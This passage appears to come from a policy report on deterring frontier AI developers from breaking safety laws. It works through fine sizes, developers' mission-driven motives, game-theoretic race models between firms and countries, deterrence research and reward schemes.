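Once a regulator has discovered an illegal run, the developer can expect to be punished, so p is close to 1. Suppose the run has reached twice the limit and the developer faces a flat fine of $9 billion. If the developer stops, it keeps a $1 billion gain and pays the fine, losing $8 billion overall. If it continues to ten times the limit, it gains $5 billion and pays the same fine, losing only $4 billion. Imposing the maximum fine for any excess therefore encourages the developer to finish the run.

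For example, a training run might be worth $1 billion to a developer if it stops at twice the compute limit and $5 billion if it finishes. If the penalty is $2.5 billion for stopping there and $9 billion for finishing, the developer loses $1.5 billion by stopping and $4 billion by finishing, so it stops. For stopping to be the better choice, the penalty for finishing must exceed the penalty for stopping by more than the rest of the run is worth, which here is $5 billion minus $1 billion, or $4 billion.

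Daily penalties have the right structure because they keep growing until the developer stops, but current proposals set them too low for this example. At the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, another 90 days of training would add $900 million in penalties, less than a quarter of what the developer would gain by continuing. The act's prison sentences for wilful defiance would probably worry the developer's managers more than the fines.

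A low fine for stopping can also encourage a developer to start an illegal run as an experiment and abandon it if early results are poor. At p = 0.5, the fine for stopping at twice the limit must exceed $2 billion for the expected fine to outweigh the $1 billion gain from getting that far.

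## Developers who act from a mission

The calculations so far assume that a developer breaks a rule for money, but the people who run these companies also give other reasons for building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Other leaders want to make AI safe, or to keep it out of worse hands. If they believe that breaking a rule serves such a mission, they gain something from the violation that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

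### The mission term

Let M be the largest sum that a developer's leaders would give up for what a violation contributes to their mission. The developer then breaks the rule when

G + M > p × F

G is still the financial gain, p the probability of a sanction and F the fine. If the leaders think the violation would damage the mission, M is negative and a smaller fine is enough to deter them.

The illegal training run has a gain of $100 billion and a sanction probability of about 0.19, so a fine must exceed $529 billion to deter it. If the developer also values the run's benefit to its mission at M = $50 billion, the fine must exceed $794 billion. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so no fine could deter Anthropic from a violation worth more than about $285 billion to it. The run passes that limit once M exceeds $185 billion.

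M can easily get that high if leaders count lives saved. At $10 million per life, the figure Extinction Bounties uses, $185 billion is the value of 18,500 lives. The World Health Organization estimates that chronic diseases kill about 43 million people a year. A leader who expected the run to bring a cure for all these diseases four hours sooner would therefore ignore any survivable fine. Even at $10,000 per life, bringing the cure six months sooner would be enough.

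The run makes the company five percentage points more likely to win. If its leader fears human extinction and believes that this company winning instead of a rival would lower the risk by just 1 in 22,000, M again reaches $185 billion.

### From a mission to a violation

The reasoning that leads from a good cause to a broken law has four steps:

1. Someone will build AI of this power whatever we do.
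2. We would build it more safely than our rivals, or put it to better use.
3. If we fall behind, the world is worse off.
4. We may therefore break a rule that slows us down.

The belief that powerful AI is inevitable predates OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk reasoned similarly when he launched xAI in 2023. NBC San Diego reported that he would have paused the development of superintelligence if he could, but thought this unrealistic and decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that the only choices were to be "a spectator or a participant".

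Musk repeated the point in a later remark quoted by Friedman. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred to take part, and it was now "pedal to the metal". This time he didn't claim that he would build the technology more safely than anyone else.

Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and weren't confident that it would go well. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the company "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

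OpenAI took a similar position in its 2018 charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promised there that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. Euronews found no such promise in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026.

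Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the clearest statement of the idea that falling behind harms the world. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

This reasoning has problems even before a developer uses it to justify breaking the law. The belief that frontier AI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling, because only a few companies can build frontier models, and each one that tries gives the others another reason to compete. And if five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, and all five have a financial interest in believing it. Still, a mistaken belief can motivate a violation as easily as a correct one.

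The step from falling behind to breaking the rule is the weakest in the argument, because the rule may be part of what makes the company safer. Suppose the leaders estimate the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if they win and 10 percent if a rival does. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the overall risk is 8.5 percent. If skipping safety tests raised their chance of winning to 35 percent without making their model more dangerous, the overall risk would fall to 8.25 percent. But if skipping the tests also raised the risk from their own model from 5 to 6 percent, the overall risk would be 8.6 percent, slightly higher than if they had followed the rule. Leaders who care about safety should therefore break a safety rule only if they think it does very little for safety.

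### Racing and breaking the law

No frontier developer is publicly known to have said it would break a binding safety law for its mission. The statements above are about entering a race or refusing to slow down alone, and both are legal.

There is better evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and its policy now separates what it will do alone from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse. Rewriting a policy openly is not a violation, and even California's SB 53 allows a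 company to change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

When the US government intervened in 2026, the developers complied. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June even though it disputed the evidence behind the order. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). But these were easy cases, because anyone could see whether the models were on sale, and complying delayed the developers by weeks, which was not enough to lose them the race. They are weak evidence of what a developer would do with a secret training run if it believed that transformative AI was months away.

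OpenAI's missing risk tiers aren't conclusive either. The company denies breaking the law, and commercial haste would explain the omission at least as well as a mission would.

### When the mission favours obedience

A developer founded because AI might be dangerous has a strong reason to obey rules meant to reduce the danger. If its leaders think a violation would endanger people or destroy public trust in them, M is negative. In the training-run example, an M of −$60 billion would cut the necessary fine from $529 billion to about $212 billion, and an M of −$100 billion would cut it to zero.

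Events in 2026 suggest that many people in the industry want outside limits. In July, 1,134 employees of leading developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides.

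The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown. It is often described instead as a call for the slowdown itself.

More direct requests followed in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Days later, Amodei published an essay calling on governments to make every frontier company admit independent evaluators. He also called on companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder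 Demis Hassabis backed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and outlined a law with mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that builds better AI.

This may reveal little about motives, because signing a statement is easy and a company in the lead profits when everyone slows down. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between AI evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

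Some evidence does suggest that these leaders would make sacrifices for their mission. Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though its stalled sales may have been another reason. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the company admitted outside evaluators without waiting for a law. Overall, the requests are good evidence that these leaders want their rivals bound, but weaker evidence that they would obey the rule if it became expensive.

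### Wanting a rule and breaking it

A developer can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as in that position. But David Sacks answered the September proposals by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they didn't, it would show they were after regulatory capture.

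The table shows how this could look to leaders who care only about avoiding a catastrophe. The percentages are their estimates of the risk, and the numbers are invented.

| | Rivals obey | Rivals break the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer obeys | 3% | 12% |
| The developer breaks the rule | 6% | 10% |

Mission-driven leaders want the rule because the risk is lowest when everyone obeys, and they will obey it if their rivals do. But if their rivals cheat, they will cheat too, because they would rather win a dangerous race than lose it to people they trust less. With these numbers, they obey as long as they put the chance that their rivals are cheating below 60 percent. Inspecting the rivals could therefore get such a developer to comply even without a larger fine. A developer that wants only profit may instead be most tempted to cheat when everyone else is obeying.

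Anthropic's policy has much the same structure. The company promises to delay development if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and it hasn't yet matched them. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. A developer that accepts this might obey a rule that delays it by two months but break one that delays it by a year, even if both carry the same penalty.

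### What deters people who don't want money

Much of the research on offenders with non-financial motives is about political violence. AI executives are not terrorists and have far more to lose, so this research is useful here only for understanding how people respond to punishment when they care more about a cause than about money.

Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero (2005) studied 1,101 attempted aircraft hijackings between 1931 and 2003. The security measures and penalties they examined made hijackings by ordinary criminals less likely, but had no detectable effect on those by terrorists. LaFree, Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a lower risk of attacks. The results for the other measures better supported the theory that harsh treatment provokes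 a backlash.

Committed offenders also look for other ways to reach the same goal. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but led terrorists to take hostages in other ways. This is a reason to leave AI developers lawful ways to pursue their goals. A developer that wants to cure diseases has less reason to exceed a compute limit if it can get permission to build a specialised medical model.

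Rewards for obeying may work better than heavier penalties. Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) studied Israel's actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004 and found that conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer attacks, while repressive ones were followed by no change or an increase. A government could similarly give compliant developers computing time for safety or medical research, which would appeal directly to their mission in a way that a fine does not.

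Research on corporate crime suggests that morality can matter more than punishment. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996) asked business students and executives how likely they would be to commit corporate crimes described to them. Those who thought the act was seriously wrong paid little attention to costs and benefits, while the others responded to the threat of sanctions. In a survey of Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and that perceived legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment.

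Developers should therefore be more likely to comply with a rule if they think it is fair and see it applied to everyone. But neither study covered people who thought they had a duty to break the law, which is the case that matters most here.

### Money still matters to a mission

Building frontier AI is very expensive. Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it funds research on frontier models and gives the company influence over the industry. A fine therefore damages the mission as well as profits, provided the company pays it while still competing to build frontier AI.

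In an earlier example, $10 billion of extra computing raised a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. Losing that money to a fine would lower the chance by the same amount. Suppose a leader cares only about winning, and the illegal training run raises the chance of winning by five points. The run stops being worthwhile once the expected fine exceeds $50 billion. At p = 0.19, that requires a fine of about $265 billion, half of what would deter a developer that wants only profit.

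This fine doesn't have to grow with the importance of the mission, because the leader's gain and loss are both changes in its chance of winning. The earlier result, that a large enough M outweighed any fine the developer could survive, applies when the fine leaves the mission's resources intact, either because it comes after the race or because investors replace the money. Anthropic's listing and private placement brought in $119.5 billion, so replacing a few billion would not be hard.

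Removing the company from the race would deter such a leader more reliably. A one-in-seven chance of removal cancels the gain from raising the chance of winning from 30 to 35 percent, just as the same chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize would. The leader would therefore comply at p = 0.19, however much the mission was worth. Personal prosecution could have a similar effect on leaders who think the project depends on them. A laggard is harder to deter because it has less to lose.

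### People who don't share the mission

A chief executive with a mission still needs the cooperation of people with more ordinary motives. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly make a company break the law, even if the violation was profitable. A Delaware judge wrote in a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but they must still obey the law.

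Employees have more immediate power, because a few engineers who refuse to work on an illegal training run, or who report it, could end it. But they won't always push a company towards caution. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff, many of whom had shares they were about to sell, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

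Suppliers may be the easiest to deter because they gain so little from the violation. Suppose a developer rents $2 billion of computing power for the illegal run, and the cloud company keeps 40 percent of that, or $800 million, as profit. At p = 0.19, a fine of about $4.2 billion would make the cloud company refuse the work. That is less than a hundredth of the fine needed to deter the developer. The law would have to make suppliers check what their largest customers are training, since they could otherwise claim ignorance. Fining suppliers would also do little to deter Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which own much of the computing power they use.

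## Penalties when several firms are racing

Most of the calculations so far treat a developer's gain from a violation as a fixed amount. In a race, the gain also depends on what the other developers do, so the same fine may deter all of them or none.

### Two stable outcomes

Suppose two developers must each run safety tests. Skipping the tests is worth $2 billion to a developer if its rival complies and $6 billion if its rival skips them too. The table shows what a developer gains on average by skipping the tests, after subtracting the expected penalty.

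| Expected penalty | Net gain if the rival complies | Net gain if the rival violates | Stable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | both violate |
| $4 billion | −$2 billion | $2 billion | both comply, or both violate |
| $7 billion | −$5 billion | −$1 billion | both comply |

An outcome is stable if neither firm can do better by changing only its own conduct. At an expected penalty of $4 billion, each firm does best by matching the other, so mutual compliance and mutual violation are both stable. Mutual violation is ruled out only when the expected penalty exceeds $6 billion. If the sanction probability, p, is 0.5, that requires a fine above $12 billion.

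When the expected penalty is between $2 billion and $6 billion, whether a developer complies depends on what it thinks its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will violate with probability v, its own gain from violating averages 2 + 4v billion dollars. With an expected penalty of $4 billion, it complies as long as v is below one half. A rumour that the rival is cheating could therefore lead the developer to violate even though the law hasn't changed.

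Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give one reason why a rival's violation might raise the gain. In their model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and acceleration by either one creates a risk that costs both of them c. Let A be the value of finishing first, B the value of finishing second, and x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. Accelerating against a careful rival gains

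(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c

Against a rival that is already accelerating, the gain is larger by c, because the shared risk exists anyway. If first place is worth $60 billion more than second, x is 0.4 and c is $4 billion, the gain is $2 billion against a rival that is not accelerating and $6 billion against one that is, as in the example. The model has no fines, and without them these numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides accelerate although both would be better off if neither did.

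A rival's violation can lower a firm's gain from violating. In the toy model where saving seven weeks is worth $100 billion, it is worth about $93 billion if the rival has saved seven weeks too. If a violation were worth $6 billion against a compliant rival and $2 billion against a cheating one, an expected penalty of $4 billion would leave one firm complying and the other violating. Getting both to comply would take an expected penalty of more than $6 billion, however reliably the regulator punished the rival.

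### Enforcing the rule against everyone

In the original example, a smaller fine is enough if enforcement against both firms is credible. If each firm is sure that the other will comply, an expected penalty just above $2 billion keeps both compliant. If the regulator pursues only one firm while its rival violates freely, the pursued firm gains $6 billion by violating. At p = 0.5, the fine must exceed $4 billion if the regulator enforces against both firms and $12 billion if it enforces against only one.

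Under the smaller fine, which carries an expected penalty of $2.4 billion, a firm complies only if it puts the chance of its rival cheating below 10 percent.

Suppose the fine is $12.5 billion, but the regulator has so few lawyers that it can prosecute only one case at a time. A lone violator faces an expected penalty of $6.25 billion, but if both firms violate, each faces half that, so mutual violation becomes stable again. The regulator could solve this by announcing which firm it would prosecute first. That firm would comply whatever its rival did, leaving the regulator free to prosecute the other.

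Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares restraint by one laboratory with restraint by all in a simulation of three identical laboratories. Each devotes half of its computing power to making its models more capable, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. If all three follow the rule that maximises their joint value, the risk falls to 6 percent. If only one follows it, the other two reduce their share of computing power spent on capability from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large.

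Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord can reduce risk through better safety work but doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up.

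### What the race models add

These results, like those below, are deductions from assumptions. Nobody has observed how frontier developers respond to one another's violations.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When n teams compete without knowing anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of

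μ ÷ (e × n)

or 1 if that is lower. The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1, so that skipping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
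| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The paper's model doesn't include penalties, but they are easy to add. Suppose enmity is 1, nobody knows any team's capability, and the penalty is proportional to the precautions a team skips. For two teams to choose full safety, the expected penalty for skipping all precautions must be at least half the value of a successful project, rising to 80 percent for five teams.

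The table also suggests that publishing developers' capabilities could be dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model of two firms, restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a time. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting to each other. Repeated interaction is closer to how an industry works when it releases new models every few months.

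Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing and restraint can each be stable without a regulator. Only racing is stable when the disaster risk, the firms' current profits and the pace of safety progress are low, and only restraint is stable when they are high. In between, either can last. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, add that two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, provided that each sees immediately when the other stops racing and has little doubt that the other is rational.

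The length of the race affects which penalties work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model firms that copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Unsafe firms develop faster but may lose everything in a setback. If the prize is close and unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, there are three cases:

- When the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, unsafe development wins, and the firms as a group are better off for it.
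- Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development still wins, although the firms would earn more if all of them were safe.
- Above 78 percent, firms choose safety without being told to.

The middle range widens as more firms join, because a single reckless firm can win the prize. In this model, a firm caught cutting corners loses its revenue for that round. This penalty deters little when the prize is near, but strongly when the prize is distant and most of the money comes from current sales. Fines based on turnover may also deter little late in a real race.

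Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in a version of their model with many rounds, where any round may be the last. With the earlier numbers, accelerating against a careful rival gains $2 billion if the race ends in that round. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, careful development is stable as long as it earns about $222 million more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development must earn $2 billion more per round. A penalty that recurs every round could make up the difference, but it would have to be nine times as large near the end of the race, when the chance has risen from 10 to 50 percent.

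*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay private regulators that AI companies are required to hire. If it pays regulators only for the violations they catch, the system collapses. Companies behave when they see that a regulator is competent, so the regulator earns no bounties and stops investing in detection. The companies then go back to cutting corners. Paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that misses unsafe conduct works better, but the government then has to discover what they missed. Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties may partly avoid the collapse, because insurers would also be watching the companies.

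In one setting of the model, a detection rate of about 0.6 did best, because higher rates also stopped risky work that did more good than harm. This result assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. Bova and colleagues find that higher rates are justified when outsiders suffer too. In the model, detection always leads to a sanction, which slows the violator to half the speed of a safe company. The figure to compare with 0.6 is therefore the probability that an illegal training run is sanctioned, which is 0.19.

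All of these models leave out courts, caps on sanctions, delays in enforcement and firms that can't pay. Most also assume that the competitors are alike. The models in which firms learn by imitation rely on 50 or 100 players and many repetitions, which the real race lacks.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 people, in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. The more often players chose the unsafe option, the greater their chance of losing everything if they won, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60 and 90 percent. They were more common after the opponent had made one, and among players who had fallen behind. This supports the idea that violations spread between competitors,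 but only tentatively, because the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and the players were not running companies.

### Rivals beyond the law's reach

When a country can't punish a foreign developer, the developers it can punish are more tempted to break the rule. In the two-firm example, if the rival is abroad and ignores the rule, the domestic firm gains $6 billion instead of $2 billion by breaking it too. Prosecutors may also become more reluctant to punish a national champion, which lowers p.

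The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. But the Commission has little power over a developer that sells nothing there or keeps its best model for internal use.

The temptation also depends on how close the foreign rival is. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind and makes about four-fifths of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that a rule that delays domestic firms by a few weeks creates much less temptation than one that delays them by a year.

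A domestic rule could even raise the risk worldwide. In the same model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's development safer but slows it late in the race, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own.

An international agreement can make a domestic firm easier to deter by reducing its gain from cheating and raising the probability of a penalty, p. If foreign rivals comply, the gain falls from $6 billion to $2 billion. If prosecutors also stop protecting the firm and bring every provable case, p rises from 0.19 to 0.38, using the earlier estimates for an illegal training run. Together, these changes reduce the fine needed for deterrence from about $32 billion to about $5 billion.

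*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a pause agreed between governments can last only while the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Monitoring becomes more expensive over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which would let a cheater reach the frontier sooner. In the paper's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Even when an agreement is possible, mutual racing remains stable, so each side has to believe that the other will comply. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could start by telling each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do.

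### Paying firms to comply

A government can also reward safe conduct. Suppose it pays a bonus to every developer that passes an inspection. If violators who escape punishment also collect the bonus, a cheating firm loses it only with probability p, so a $4 billion bonus deters no more than a $4 billion fine. A bonus deters more if developers must prove that they complied and violators can't fake the proof. In the two-firm example, a bonus of a little over $2 billion per firm would then be enough without any fine, as long as each firm expected the other to comply.

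The main drawback of bonuses is their cost. Nobody has to pay a fine that deters everyone, but the government must pay a successful bonus to every firm, including those that would have complied anyway. Bonuses for the two firms would cost over $4 billion, or over $8 billion if half of all cheating firms could still collect them. If five developers could each gain $100 billion from an illegal training run, the bonuses would total more than $500 billion even with perfect inspections.

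But rewards have some advantages over fines. The size of a reward isn't limited by the firm's assets or by the constitutional limits on fines. Rewards also give honest firms a reason to stay in a voluntary system despite the risk of wrongful punishment.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments that competitors give each other. A safe firm can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the firm that takes it. When firms cut corners even though all would be better off if everyone acted safely, punishment usually works better, even if it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards work better only if they are large and speed up the recipient much more than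 they slow the giver.

When the risk of a setback is low, however, very effective punishment suppresses fast development that would have benefited everyone, whereas rewards don't. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments once the danger is clearly high. Firms that give rewards do badly in the model because others accept them without giving any in return, so in practice a government would probably have to pay for the rewards.

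Rewards that speed up safe firms are also risky if speed is part of the danger, as in Gan's model. For example, unrestricted computing time could help a compliant developer train a more dangerous model sooner.

A cheaper reward would pay a compliant developer only when its rival cheats. In the two-firm example, an $8 billion fine at p = 0.5 has an expected value of $4 billion, which leaves mutual violation stable. If a little more than half of any fine went to a rival that had complied, a firm that expected its competitor to cheat could expect just over $2 billion for complying, which is more than the $2 billion it would have gained by cheating too. Compliance would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so if both firms understood this, neither would cheat and no fines or rewards would be paid. Like Friedman's proposal to make rivals cover each other's unpaid damages, the scheme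 would give developers a reason to watch one another. It would also give them a reason to make false accusations, and if no court could fine a foreign rival, there would be nothing to share.
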